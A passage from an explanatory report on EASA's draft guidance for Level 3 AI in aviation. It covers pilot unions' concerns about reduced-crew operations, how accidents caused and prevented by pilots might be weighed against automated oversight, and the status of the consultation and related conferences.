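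Pilots' representatives also say the reason for the change matters. ECA describes eMCO as a way to stretch flight-time limits by giving pilots longer rest in flight, and warns that the concepts remove highly qualified safety professionals from the flight deck. Commercial motives don't make a system unsafe, but they are a good reason to demand that it be compared with today's crews before the change.

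A fair comparison would also count the accidents that people cause. An oversight system doesn't get tired, and removing a pilot removes that pilot's mistakes as well as the cross-checks. But investigators record the accidents pilots cause much more completely than the ones they prevent. An experienced drone pilot who looked out of the window, saw snow and cancelled the flight would have prevented the chain of events in the example, and no failure record would show it.

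### The response so far

On 5 December 2026, nearly four months after the consultation on Proposed Issue 3 closed, EASA's consultation page still offered the proposed issue and no final edition. It also offered a "comment-response document", but EASA had used that name for the comment submission form when it opened the consultation. The views of the European Cockpit Association and of Yi are therefore general positions on AI in aviation, not published replies to the draft's text on Level 3.

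EASA's 2025 conference programme included an hour-long panel on human oversight in Level 3 AI, with speakers from Boeing, Airbus, Rolls-Royce, EASA, the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology. EASA (2026) announced that its September 2026 conference would include updates on the new concept paper. AVweb reported that the last day would end with a panel on the benefits and risks of advanced automation, but its article predates the panel and includes none of the arguments.

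EASA's 2023 roadmap listed preparing to certify advanced automation as one of the issues the agency still had to address. Proposed Issue 3 is the last concept paper planned under that roadmap. EASA intends to consolidate its guidance after the consultation. Developers of Level 3 systems will need that guidance to specify how independent an oversight system must be and who is accountable for its decisions.
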